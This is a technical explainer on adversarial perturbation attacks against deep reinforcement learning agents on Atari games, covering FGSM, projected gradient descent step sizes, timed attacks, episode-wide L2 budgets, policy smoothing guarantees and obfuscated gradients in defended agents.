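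Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on the attack used to test it. Visual Foresight, a 2017 method, predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions, and switches to the predicted action if the real frame leads to a suspiciously different action. On Pong at a budget of 0.01, it restored the return to 21 against whole-stack FGSM. The return was only 0.4 against UAP-O, and the agent lost every point against the precomputed version of Xiao and colleagues' attack. A constant perturbation may survive in the predicted frame because it is also present in the frames used for the prediction, though Tekgul and Marchal did not test this. Whole-stack attacks include newest-frame attacks as a special case, but a single FGSM step does not find the most damaging whole-stack attack, and here it missed attacks against which the defence fails.

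### Attacking only some decisions

All of these attacks perturb nearly every frame. A budget can also limit how many of the agent's decisions the attacker may interfere with, which Kos and Song studied on Pong in 2017. Their A3C agent receives one 42 by 42 frame at a time, so each perturbation enters the input only once instead of recurring in overlapping stacks.

They first compared FGSM with random noise on every frame. The noise severely damaged play only once its maximum reached about 0.05, while FGSM succeeded at far lower levels. The noise was uniform between 0 and its maximum, so it could only brighten pixels. At a maximum of 0.05, it brightened the image by 0.025 on average, and some of the damage may have come from this shift rather than from the randomness.

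They then fixed FGSM's epsilon at 0.001 and varied the timing. Perturbing every tenth frame and leaving the other nine clean was not very effective. Computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine worked as well as computing a new one for each frame. The first attack was therefore weak because it left frames clean, not because it computed perturbations less often. The success of reuse, like that of constant perturbations, suggests that one perturbation can work on many similar frames.

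Their third attack perturbed a frame only when the agent's value estimate, the second output of an A3C network, exceeded 1.4. They reasoned that a high value means the agent is about to score. The attack made about 120 perturbations per episode, compared with 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, and reduced the agent's returns much more. Kos and Song give the returns as graphs, for one game and one training method, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

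Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead attack only when the agent's preference for one action exceeds a threshold. They measure this preference as the highest action probability minus the lowest, using a softmax to convert a DQN's Q-values into probabilities. In the earlier Pong example, "up" has a probability of 0.83 and "down" 0.17, so the preference is 0.66. When the ball is far away and the Q-values are 0.70 and 0.69, the preference is about 0.005. A threshold of 0.3 would select only the first decision. A threshold on the agent's value would treat both decisions the same, because the best action is worth 0.7 in each.

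According to Hussenot and colleagues, this timed attack did as much damage as the one by Huang and colleagues while attacking only 25 per cent of the frames. The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because Lin and colleagues also used the slower Carlini-Wagner attack instead of FGSM. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes timed attacks as more covert than attacks at every step. Lin and colleagues also proposed an "enchanting" attack, which predicts future frames and plans a series of actions that lead the agent to a chosen state. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, reports a success rate of 70 per cent for this attack.

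Xiao and colleagues also tested which frames matter, but used those frames to compute their single perturbation. In a driving simulator, the attack was stronger when the gradients came from the fifth of early frames with the most widely spread Q-values than when they came from the fifth with the least spread. They offer a proof that attacking frames with widely spread Q-values lowers the expected return more. The proof assumes that the agent loses more from the changed action wherever its Q-values are more spread out, which is most of what the proof needs to show. This assumption can fail when the attack only moves the agent to a second-best action of nearly equal value, because the agent then loses little however widely the values of the other actions are spread.

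A limit on the number of attacked steps is ambiguous when the agent uses stacks, because it could count altered frames or affected decisions. Lin and colleagues' attacker could rewrite the agent's memory, so attacking 25 per cent of decisions leaves the other 75 per cent clean. An attacker who alters every fourth frame as it arrives changes 25 per cent of frames but affects 100 per cent of decisions, because every four-frame stack contains an altered frame.

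### One L2 budget for the whole episode

Hussenot and colleagues suggested, as future work, giving the attacker a norm budget for the whole episode, to save up or to spend heavily when it matters. With an L2 norm, such a budget B requires

√(‖η₁‖² + ‖η₂‖² + … + ‖η_T‖²) ≤ B,

where η₁ to η_T are the perturbations at the T decisions of the episode. If each has the same size b, the total is b√T. An attacker who spends 0.168 at each of 2,000 decisions therefore uses 0.168 × √2,000, or about 7.5. The total grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so an episode four times as long only doubles it.

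An episode budget of 7.5 is much more dangerous than a limit of 0.168 per decision because the attacker can perturb some decisions less and others more. In the earlier linear example, changing the agent's move when the paddle had to meet the ball took a perturbation of 0.4, so the limit of 0.168 was too small. A budget of 7.5 for the episode allows about 350 perturbations of that size, since 0.4 × √350 is just under 7.5. Losing a game of Pong takes only 21 missed balls, so the attacker can change more than 16 moves for each miss.

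Even the total over an episode does not reflect when the perturbations were applied. On Kos and Song's frames, an FGSM perturbation of 0.001 has an L2 norm of 0.042. Over an episode, the 120 perturbations timed using the value function have a combined L2 norm of 0.46, and the 125 evenly spaced ones have a combined norm of 0.47, but the attack timed using the value function did far more harm.

The total perturbation also depends on whether it is computed over individual frames or over stacks, which count each frame four times. If an attacker changes every value of each new frame by 0.001, each frame's perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.084, and the L2 norm over 2,000 frames is 3.8. Computed over stacks, the norm is 7.5 for the same altered frames.

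Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) used an episode-wide L2 budget to prove guarantees about the return, in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each observation before it acts. Suppose that without an attack this noisy agent reaches some target return with probability p. Under any attack with a total L2 norm of at most B, it still reaches the target with a probability of at least

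Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Adding a perturbation to a noisy observation shifts the centre of the noise, and over the whole episode the attacker can shift it by at most B. If B is small compared with σ, the shifted noise is hard to tell apart from the original, so the range of outcomes cannot change much. A real attacker can choose each perturbation after seeing how the game has gone so far. The usual proofs for image classifiers do not cover this case, but Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula's bound still holds.

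Suppose a noisy Pong agent with σ = 0.2 scores the full 21 in 99 per cent of games. The worst possible return is −21, so if the probability of scoring 21 is at least P, the average return is at least −21 + 42P.

| Episode budget B | Guaranteed probability of scoring 21 | Guaranteed average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 17.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | −10.5 |
| 7.5 | Practically 0 | −21 |

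These budgets are tiny for an episode. An attacker that uses a budget of 0.2 on one frame can change every pixel by 0.6 of a grey level, or a single pixel by 51 levels. Spread over 2,000 frames, the same budget changes each pixel by about 0.014 of a level. To guarantee a probability of 0.91 at a budget of 7.5, the agent would need noise with a standard deviation of 7.5 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, which would hide the game completely. The L2 limit of 1.5 per stack that He and colleagues used on Atari in 2026 would come to 67 over 2,000 decisions.

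Policy smoothing's guarantee covers the return, so an attacker may still change individual actions as long as the score holds up. A certificate for a single decision guarantees the action instead, and supports a conclusion about the return only if enough decisions in the episode are certified. Policy smoothing protects only the agent that plays with the noise, and that agent may score lower than the original even without an attack. The value of p is estimated from a finite number of test games, so in practice the bound holds with a stated statistical confidence, such as 99 per cent.

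The noise and the budget must also cover the same arrays. Suppose the agent adds noise to each frame once, when it arrives, and keeps the noisy frame in its stack. The bound then applies to an attacker who alters each frame once, before the noise is added. The proof does not cover an attacker who rewrites old frames at every decision, because that attacker can respond to noise the agent has already drawn.

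## How does a projected-gradient attack differ from a single step?

FGSM uses a single gradient, computed at the clean input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a shorter step, computes a new gradient at the point it has reached, and steps again, so it can change direction when the gradient changes. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss.

### The algorithm under an L-infinity budget

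The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α and a step count K. For each stack x, the attack then runs as follows.

1. Run the network on x and record the preferred action a*, which stays fixed for the rest of the attack.
2. Choose a starting point x₀, either x itself or a random point within ε of it.
3. Compute the gradient g of the loss −log p(a*) at the current point xₖ.
4. Move every value by α in the direction of its slope: z = xₖ + α · sign(g).
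5. Project z, which means returning any value more than ε from its clean value to the nearest permitted one.
6. Clip any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The result is xₖ₊₁.
7. Repeat lines 3 to 6 until K steps are complete, then give the last point to the agent.

For example, a pixel might start at grey level 110, with a budget of 3 levels and a step of 2. If the slope is positive at the first two points, the pixel moves to 112 and then to 114, which the projection cuts back to 113. If the slope is negative at the third point, the next step moves the pixel to 111.

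Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, describe FGSM as the special case with a single step of size ε. Because the usual untargeted loss may leave the agent with an action nearly as good as a*, they generate perturbations for training by minimising the average action value instead, weighted by the probability that the agent takes each action. With the earlier Pong values, this average is 0.83 × 0.7 + 0.17 × (−0.9) = 0.43 on the clean input, and the attacker tries to push it towards −0.9. The loop works with either loss.

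### The L2 version

Under an L2 budget B, lines 4 and 5 change. The step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α:

z = xₖ + α · g / ‖g‖₂.

Without the division, a steep gradient would produce a very large step and a shallow gradient a very small one. The projection then computes the L2 norm of the whole perturbation η = z − x and, if it exceeds B, multiplies every entry by B / ‖η‖₂.

Suppose the L2 budget B is 0.2, the current perturbation of two pixels is (0.2, 0), and the gradient now points only along the second pixel. A step of 0.15 gives (0.2, 0.15), whose norm is 0.25. Rescaling to the budget multiplies both entries by 0.8, which gives (0.16, 0.12). This shrinks the change to the first pixel even though the gradient there is zero. Under L-infinity, each pixel has its own limit, so changing one pixel never shrinks the change to another.

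Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping to this range after the rescaling can only bring values closer to the clean ones, so the perturbation remains within B, but it may not use the full budget.

### When the slopes change along the way

An invented example shows how the extra gradients can help. Suppose changing two pixels by aε and bε changes the loss by 3a − b + 4ab. The slope for the second pixel is −1 + 4a, which is negative at the clean input but positive once a exceeds 0.25.

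| L-infinity attack from the clean input | Final (a, b) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (1, −1) | 0 |
| PGD, ten steps of 0.1ε | (1, 0.4) | 4.2 |
| PGD, ten steps of 0.25ε | (1, 1) | 6 |
| PGD, ten steps of 2ε | (−1, 1) | −8 |

FGSM darkens the second pixel because its slope is negative at the start, and the interaction between the pixels cancels the whole gain. PGD with steps of 0.1ε also begins by darkening it, but reverses after three steps and brightens it for the other seven. With steps of 0.25ε, the steps left after the reversal cover enough distance to reach the best point. Steps of 2ε jump back and forth between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and an even number of them ends at the worse of the two. An attacker could avoid this by keeping the best point visited instead of the final one.

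Without the term 4ab, the loss would be linear, and all four attacks would end at (1, −1) and raise the loss by 4. Nine of the ten gradients would therefore be unnecessary. Iteration helps only if slopes change sign within the budget. A network made of linear pieces has constant slopes until the perturbation crosses into another piece. A larger budget generally makes such a crossing more likely.

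Qu, Ong and colleagues derive a defence from the linear case in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They approximate the agent's action probabilities linearly, using their slopes at the clean input, and assume that the approximation errors for any two actions cancel. Under these assumptions, a single signed step narrows the gap between two actions' probabilities as much as an L-infinity budget allows. They train agents to have a large gap and a small gradient at the clean input. Since a small gradient there doesn't guarantee small slopes elsewhere within the budget, an iterative attack tests such an agent more severely than FGSM does.

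### How far can the steps reach?

The step size matters as much as the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues start their DQN attack at the clean input and say that the step size is typically α = ε/K. The K steps then add up to ε, so the attack can reach the edge of the region but not cross it, and projection is never needed. In their formula, the operator written "proj" takes the sign of the gradient.

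If a pixel's gradient has one sign in seven of ten PGD steps and the opposite sign in the other three, steps of ε/10 leave the pixel 0.4ε from its clean value. At the Atari budget of 1/255, ε is one grey level, so PGD changes the pixel by 0.4 of a level, whereas FGSM changes it by a full level. Rounding the frame to whole levels would erase the PGD change and keep the FGSM change.

Whether 0.4ε is a good stopping point depends on the loss. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel stopped there because the attack ran out of steps. Suppose instead that changing one pixel by c times ε changes the loss by 2c − 3c², which peaks at c = 1/3. Ten steps of 0.1ε take the pixel up to 0.4ε, after which it alternates between 0.3ε and 0.4ε. It again takes seven steps up and three down, but the loss ends 0.32 higher, close to the maximum gain of 0.33. FGSM moves the pixel to ε, which lowers the loss by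 1. Short steps work well when the peak is nearby inside the region, but they can run out before reaching a distant one.

Several other attacks follow the same rule, including the ten-step attack in Mohan and colleagues' library and Fischer and colleagues' attack, which takes four steps of 0.001 under a budget of 0.004. An image-classifier example in SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* also takes ten steps, each of 0.02, under a budget of 0.2.

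Raising K under this rule makes each step smaller but doesn't change the total distance. With a budget of 1/255, each of fifty steps is 0.02 of a grey level, and together they add up to one level. Zhang and colleagues ran both 10-step and 50-step attacks. In *SA DQN*, the guide to their code, the command for the longer attack changes only the number of iterations, so how far that attack can travel depends on how the code sets α. If α is ε/K, the 50-step attack can travel ε, the same as the 10-step attack. If α stays at ε/10, it can travel 5ε, although either version could be called "50-step PGD".

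*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) uses 30 steps of size ε/10 to attack Atari agents trained for robustness, and FGSM to attack ordinary ones. The 30 steps can add up to a distance of 3ε, enough to cross the region from edge to edge (2ε) and come halfway back.

### Steps longer than the region is wide

Wu and Vorobeychik tested Atari agents at budgets between 5/255 and 25/255. Their PGD attack takes 30 steps of size 0.1, while their single-step attack, RI-FGSM (RI for random initialisation), takes one step of 0.375 after a random start.

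Wu and Vorobeychik's appendix converts the step of 0.375 to about 95.5 for frames that run from 0 to 255, so the 0.375 is on the scale from 0 to 1. Neither their paper nor the instructions published with their code state a scale for PGD's step of 0.1. It could be a tenth of the budget, as in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, but the more natural reading is 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 grey levels, because their Atari code builds on RADIAL's, which scales frames to that range. It cannot be a tenth of a grey level, because thirty steps of that size could move a pixel by at most 3 levels. Budgets of 10/255 and 20/255 would then allow the same attack, yet one of their Pong agents scored 20.8 under PGD at the smaller budget and −20.8 at the larger.

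On that reading, every PGD step at 10/255 overshoots. Each pixel can range from 10 levels below its clean value to 10 above, so a step of 25.5 levels takes it out of this 20-level region from any position. The projection then moves the pixel back to the edge. Unless a slope is exactly zero or the valid pixel range intervenes, every value is at one edge or the other after every step, so the whole stack sits at a corner of the region. The attack tries at most 30 corners and no points between them. The attack with steps of 2ε behaved the same way in the two-pixel example.

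The steps become smaller relative to the allowed region as the budget grows. Above a budget of 12.75 grey levels, the region is wider than one step. With a budget of 20/255, a pixel at the lower edge whose slope turns positive moves from −20 to +5.5 and needs another step to reach the upper edge.

The 0.375 step is about 96 levels, nearly twice the width of the region even at 25/255. RI-FGSM therefore ends at a corner, with the same exceptions, and the random start affects only where the attacker computes the gradient.

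### Random starts and restarts

For a random start under L-infinity, the attacker usually adds a separate random number between −ε and ε to each input value. The random start helps when the gradient at the clean input is zero or misleading.

Zhang and colleagues describe some losses whose gradient is zero at the clean input. These losses measure how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from those on the clean input, so they are at their minimum there, and an attack that starts there never moves. Cross-entropy has the same problem if the attacker uses all the clean probabilities as the target instead of the single action a*. In the Pong example, the slope of the loss is proportional to the current probability of "down" minus its target probability. This is 0.17 − 0 = 0.17 when "up" is the only target action, but 0.17 − 0.17 = 0 when the clean probabilities are the target. For agents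 with continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues move the attack off this point by adding fresh random noise at every step.

A random start can also weaken an attack, because a pixel may begin on the wrong side of its clean value. On a linear loss, a pixel that starts at −0.6ε and can move only ε ends at 0.4ε. The average endpoint over all starting points is 0.75ε, so a random start with α = ε/K loses a quarter of the gain that FGSM would achieve. The steps must add up to at least 2ε to guarantee that every pixel can reach either edge.

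On a curved loss, a random start can succeed even when the clean start fails. In the two-pixel example, a single step of 2ε from a random point reaches the best corner, (1, 1), if a starts above 0.25 and b above −0.75. About 33 per cent of starting points meet both conditions, so the chance that at least one of ten independent restarts succeeds is 98 per cent.

Wu and Vorobeychik use up to 1,000 random starts per decision. One version of their attack stops at the first start that changes the agent's action, while the other tries all 1,000 and keeps the perturbation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. They added these attacks because some of their agents had obfuscated gradients, including a Pong agent whose gradients were nearly zero almost everywhere. If each start had a 1 in 200 chance of changing the action, a single start would almost always fail, but 1,000 independent starts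 would have a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success.

If the version that picks the lowest Q-value reduces the return more than PGD does, the cause may be the worse replacement action rather than the number of starts.

Adding restarts or steps to an attack cannot prove an agent safe. Zhang and colleagues note that the local maximum an attack finds can be far from the true maximum, so they report action certification rates, the share of decisions proved unchangeable within the budget, alongside returns under PGD.

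### Step sizes in image classification

Research on image classifiers offers two rules between these extremes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018), which made PGD a standard attack, used a step of 2.5ε/K in some of its tests. The K steps add up to 2.5ε, enough to cross the region from any starting point and still move along its edge. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) recommended 1.25ε for a single step after a random start. On a linear loss, this leaves pixels an average of 0.86ε from their original values after clipping.

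Wong and colleagues used a step of 0.375 on handwritten digits, which is 1.25 times their budget of 0.3. Wu and Vorobeychik cite that algorithm and probably took the number from it. On Atari, with a budget of 10/255, the same 1.25ε rule would give a step of only 0.049.

The table applies each rule to a budget of 10 grey levels, using ten steps where the rule doesn't specify K. For Wu and Vorobeychik's PGD, the calculation assumes that the step size is on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

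| Rule | Steps | Step in grey levels | Total distance, as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ε/K | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Madry and colleagues, 2.5ε/K | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, ε/10 | 30 | 1 | 3 |
| Wu and Vorobeychik, 0.1 | 30 | 25.5 | 76.5 |
| Wong and colleagues, 1.25ε, random start | 1 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| Wu and Vorobeychik, 0.375, random start | 1 | 95.6 | 9.6 |

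Single-step attacks with a random start, such as RI-FGSM, can also become useless during training. Wu and Vorobeychik saw this on FruitBot, a game from the Procgen collection, where some agents scored almost perfectly under RI-FGSM but 30-step PGD still defeated them. The researchers stopped training at that point because further training on RI-FGSM perturbations made the agents less robust. Agents may resist an attack more easily if it tests only corners, but the researchers did not isolate the effect of the step size.

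### The cost per decision

PGD needs K gradients for each decision, and each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. At the 1.3 milliseconds per step that Tekgul and Marchal measured for FGSM, ten steps take about 13 milliseconds, which just fits between two emulator frames. Thirty steps take 39 milliseconds, and fifty take 65, almost the whole interval between two decisions. A thousand random starts would take 1.3 seconds if the attacker tried them one after another. The attacker can run many of them in parallel on a graphics card, but the steps of one PGD run must happen in sequence because each begins where the last one ended.

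In an emulator test, the experimenter can pause the game to compute a perturbation. Computing time matters more in training, where the software may have to perturb millions of frames. Wu and Vorobeychik call PGD a major bottleneck in training. For their Atari agents, they replaced it with RI-FGSM and stored each perturbation with its frame for reuse. One of their training runs, on the Procgen game FruitBot, took 10 hours with RI-FGSM. Another, on the Procgen game Jumper, took 34 hours with ten-step PGD, though the difference between the games may account for part of the gap. On simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues found that ten gradient steps per perturbation did not make training ten times slower, because the simulator often took most of the time.

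## Do more steps lower the return further?

Extra gradient steps rarely lower the return further for an agent with no defence, because a single step usually ruins its play. They can lower it a lot for agents trained to resist attacks. One such Pong agent scored 20.7 under a single step and −17.7 under thirty. Thirty steps had no effect on some other defended agents, although those agents lost nearly every point when the attack used single steps from many random starting points.

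### Agents without a defence

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues compared FGSM with ten-step PGD on four games in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents with DQN and with two methods that learn a policy directly, A2C (a close relative of A3C) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). They averaged each return over five episodes.

The table shows the A2C agents' returns under two of the four losses tested. The critic loss steers the agent towards actions with a low estimated value. For the deceptive loss, the attacker trains a second agent to score as badly as possible, then perturbs the victim's input so that the victim copies that agent.

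| Game | Noise level | No attack | Critic loss, FGSM | Critic loss, PGD | Deceptive loss, FGSM | Deceptive loss, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.006 | 13,564 | 168 | 437 | 47 | 301 |
| Pong | 0.008 | 21 | −21 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Space Invaders | 0.014 | 634 | 150 | 148 | 80 | 27 |
| Beam Rider | 0.014 | 15,222 | 208 | 248 | 455 | 188 |

On Pong, the agent already loses every point after one step, so nine more can't lower the return. On Qbert with the critic loss, PGD did less damage than FGSM, although both removed at least 96 per cent of the score. Random noise at the same level did no harm on Qbert; the agent still scored 14,394. The first gradient step therefore accounts for nearly all the damage.

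The noise levels refer to the L2 norm, unlike most Atari budgets. The paper's formula for a gradient step multiplies the step size by √d, as in the 2017 matching rule. If the noise levels use the same scaling, a level of 0.008 typically changes each value by two grey levels. Without the scaling, an L2 norm of 0.008 spread over a full stack would change each value by about a hundredth of a grey level, which could hardly turn a score of 21 into −21.

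FGSM and PGD were compared across four losses, four games and three kinds of agent. PPO agents faced only two of the losses, which leaves 40 comparisons. The next table counts how often each attack left the lower average return. Cross-entropy is the usual untargeted loss, and the divergence loss measures how far the action probabilities have moved from those on the clean input.

| Loss | PGD lower | FGSM lower | Equal |
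|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Divergence | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Deceptive | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 17 | 5 |

Qiaoben and colleagues conclude that PGD is generally the stronger attack, but their results support this only for the deceptive loss. With the other three losses, FGSM produced the lower return 14 times and PGD 12 times. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread between episodes, so the counts mostly show that PGD's ten steps gave no consistent advantage.

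Other experiments on ordinary agents are either consistent with this or inconclusive. For their undefended DQNs, Wu and Vorobeychik report only 30-step PGD. At every budget they tried, it reduced the return to the lowest possible score on Pong and to zero on Freeway, Bank Heist and RoadRunner. In tests by Fischer and colleagues, a single step of 0.004 was enough to reduce a DQN's return to zero on Freeway. Li and colleagues found lower returns under PGD than under FGSM on three games, but their PGD perturbations were also larger.

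### Were the steps too short?

FGSM's advantage on Qbert is probably not due to chance. If the printed spreads are standard deviations over five episodes, the gap between 168 and 437 is about four standard errors. One possible cause is that PGD took short steps and stopped before using its full budget.

For example, if the iterative attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the L2 budget, and every pair of gradients had a cosine of 0.2, the final perturbation would use 53 per cent of the budget, whereas FGSM uses all of it. Qiaoben and colleagues do not report their step size, so readers cannot tell from the paper alone how large a perturbation their attack could produce.

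The returns allow a partial test. If short steps were the whole explanation, PGD should do less harm than FGSM with every loss on the same agent, game and budget. The A2C agent on Qbert fits this pattern, since PGD left it with 185 to 269 more points than FGSM did under all four losses. On Beam Rider, PGD also did less harm to the A2C agent with three of the losses, but with the deceptive loss it cut the return from 455 to 188, which short steps alone can't explain. They may still have played a part, because the gradients of the deceptive loss may keep a steadier direction.

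An experimenter could settle the question by recording the final perturbation's size and loss. If PGD reached a lower loss than FGSM, its steps were badly chosen. If it reached a higher loss but the agent still scored more than under FGSM, the loss was a poor guide to the return.

### Why a higher loss can leave the return unchanged

The untargeted loss rises whenever the preferred action becomes less likely, even if the replacement is just as good. In Pong, for example, "up" and "up with the fire button" are separate actions that move the paddle the same way. The table gives invented Q-values for a moment when the paddle has to move up. The loss is the cross-entropy after a softmax over these values.

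| Input | Q(up) | Q(up with fire) | Q(down) | Loss | Paddle moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.90 | 0.78 | Up |
| After one step | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.90 | 0.86 | Up |
| After ten steps | 0.10 | 1.20 | −0.90 | 1.48 | Up |
| Aimed at "down" | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 | Down |

The ten-step attack nearly doubles the loss and changes the agent's action, but the paddle still hits the ball. The perturbation in the last row has a lower loss but makes the agent lose a point, so an attacker who chose between the two by loss would pick the harmless one.

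Qiaoben and colleagues construct a small grid world in which even a perfect untargeted attack fails to produce the worst outcome. One cell gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1, and the agent must make the same move right to reach either. An untargeted attack makes that move less likely, so it keeps the agent away from both cells. Extra gradient steps only make the attack better at blocking the move.

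Their DQN results on Space Invaders and Beam Rider fit this explanation. With the cross-entropy loss, increasing the attack from one step to ten raised the return from 80 to 172 on Space Invaders and from 189 to 211 on Beam Rider. With the deceptive loss, the same increase lowered the return from 47 to 0 on Space Invaders and from 308 to 7 on Beam Rider. The extra steps helped the attacker when the loss targeted a bad outcome for the whole game. To use this loss, the attacker must be able to play the game and must train the deceptive agent for a million training steps, compared with ten million for the DQN agents.

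Targeting the action with the lowest Q-value takes less computation, but Qiaoben and colleagues point out a weakness. A Q-value estimates the return if the agent plays normally after the chosen action, but an attacker who perturbs every decision prevents normal play. The action with the lowest Q-value may therefore not be the one that lowers the return most while the attack continues.

Changing an agent's actions may do little to lower its return in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Wu and Vorobeychik attacked eight agents whose training used mathematical bounds on the network's output. These agents scored between 30.0 and 33.8 without an attack, and between 20.7 and 21.9 under a single-step attack with a random start and a budget of 20/255. Scores this close together suggest that the attack left every agent repeating one action, perhaps "up", since a chicken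 that always walks forward still gets across sometimes. Wu and Vorobeychik don't report the agents' actions on Freeway, but they left out CoinRun, a Procgen game, because repeating one action there earned about as much as a RADIAL agent at any budget.

Theory about changed actions can miss this distinction too. Qu and colleagues motivate their 2020 defence with a bound on how much expected reward a perturbation can cost:

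loss of value ≤ 2 × (1 + γ · r_max / (1 − γ)²) × D.

Here γ is the discount factor, r_max is the largest reward for one decision, and D is 1 if a perturbation within the budget can change the agent's action on at least one input, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the right-hand side is 19,802 when D is 1. No discounted sum of such rewards can exceed 100, so the bound is useful only if no action changes. The bound is also the same whether the action switches from "up" to "up with fire" or from "up" to "down".

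### Agents trained on attacked frames

The number of steps can matter much more when the agent has been trained to resist some attacks. Wu and Vorobeychik attacked their defended agents in four ways and reported the lowest of the four average returns. They used PGD with 30 steps, three times as many as in RADIAL's own tests, RI-FGSM, which takes a single step from a random start, and two versions of RI-FGSM with 1,000 random starts. Of these two versions, "Multi" keeps the first perturbation that changes the action, and "Multi-T" keeps the one that leads to the lowest Q-value.

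The table gives average returns over 20 episodes for four agents. Adversarially trained agents learned from frames perturbed with RI-FGSM. Bound-trained agents learned using RADIAL's bounds on the Q-values, with a perturbation budget that rose in stages.

| Agent | Budget | No attack | 30-step PGD | RI-FGSM | Multi | Multi-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, adversarially trained | 10/255 | 20.8 | −17.7 | 20.7 | 15.0 | 12.7 |
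| RoadRunner, adversarially trained | 15/255 | 45,815 | 6,335 | 40,395 | 35,080 | 33,810 |
| Pong, bound-trained | 20/255 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 12.3 | −20.9 | −20.7 |
| RoadRunner, bound-trained | 15/255 | 45,320 | 45,320 | 11,945 | 4,845 | 4,505 |

PGD made the first Pong agent lose nearly every point, while RI-FGSM left it with a positive score even with 1,000 random starts. Testing with RI-FGSM alone would have suggested that the agent was almost completely robust.

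The results for Bank Heist and RoadRunner show the same pattern. Wu and Vorobeychik tested 36 adversarially trained agents across the two games at budgets of 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255. PGD gave the lowest return of the four attacks in 105 of the 108 combinations of agent and budget. The differences were often large. On Bank Heist at 15/255, for example, one agent scored 113 under PGD and more than 1,100 under each of the other attacks.

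PGD differs from RI-FGSM in more than its 29 extra steps. The agents had trained against RI-FGSM but not PGD. The losses may also differ, since Wu and Vorobeychik's PGD raises the cross-entropy, while their RI-FGSM, at least in training, lowers the average action value. The step sizes differ too, and at 10/255 both are probably larger than the width of the allowed region. A cleaner experiment would change only the number of steps and keep the loss, starting point and step rule fixed.

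Agents trained the same way can also differ in which attack harms them most. In separate runs, Wu and Vorobeychik trained three Pong agents on perturbations of up to 25/255, then attacked them at 10/255.

| Training run | 30-step PGD | RI-FGSM | Multi | Multi-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| 2 | −16.9 | 18.1 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

PGD was by far the most damaging attack on the agent from run 2. It did almost no damage to the other two agents, and the attacks with 1,000 starts did more. A researcher who trained one agent and tested it with one attack could have concluded either that this training works or that it fails.

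The choice of attack also makes no difference for the most robust agents. Two Pong agents adversarially trained with a gradually rising budget scored 21.0 under all four attacks, even at 25/255. However, failed attacks do not prove that an agent is robust, as the bound-trained agents show.

### When the gradients are obfuscated

Against the bound-trained agents, 30-step PGD was usually the weakest of the four attacks or close to it. For agents trained with a budget that rose in stages, there are 30 combinations of agent and budget across Bank Heist and RoadRunner. PGD alone gave the lowest return in only two of them, and all four attacks tied in three. The pattern was less clear for agents from the original RADIAL training, without the rising budget. On RoadRunner, for example, PGD lowered their return the most at all three budgets.

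Wu and Vorobeychik attribute the reversal to obfuscated gradients, such as the near-zero gradients in their bound-trained Pong agents. A small gradient alone does not stop PGD under an L-infinity budget, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. But if the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the step leaves that pixel unchanged.

The bound-trained RoadRunner agent in the table appears to be an extreme case. Its average return (45,320) and standard error (1,292) were the same under PGD as without an attack. Changing even a few moves would almost certainly have altered one of these figures, so PGD probably left every decision in the 20 episodes unchanged.

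A network whose output is flat close to the clean frame and changes further out would behave this way. PGD from the clean frame would have no gradient to follow, so 300 steps would take it no further than 30. A random start at a large budget can land beyond the flat region, where the gradient is useful again or the noise alone changes the action. The agent's other returns fit this explanation. At 10/255 all four attacks left its score at 45,320, while at 15/255 a single step from one random start reduced it to 11,945. Wu and Vorobeychik did not map the network's output around individual frames, so the explanation remains a guess.

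When the gradient is also zero at the random start, RI-FGSM stays there. The 1,000 starts then amount to trying 1,000 samples of random noise and keeping one that works. This search doesn't depend on gradients, but it covers only a tiny part of a 28,224-dimensional region, so the true worst-case return could be even lower.

More search did not always do more harm either. At 25/255, a third bound-trained Pong agent scored −16.6 when the attacker kept the first perturbation that worked and −6.5 when it searched all 1,000 for the lowest Q-value. This may be because Q-values are a weak guide to harm when the attack continues, though obfuscation could also have distorted the attacker's choice.

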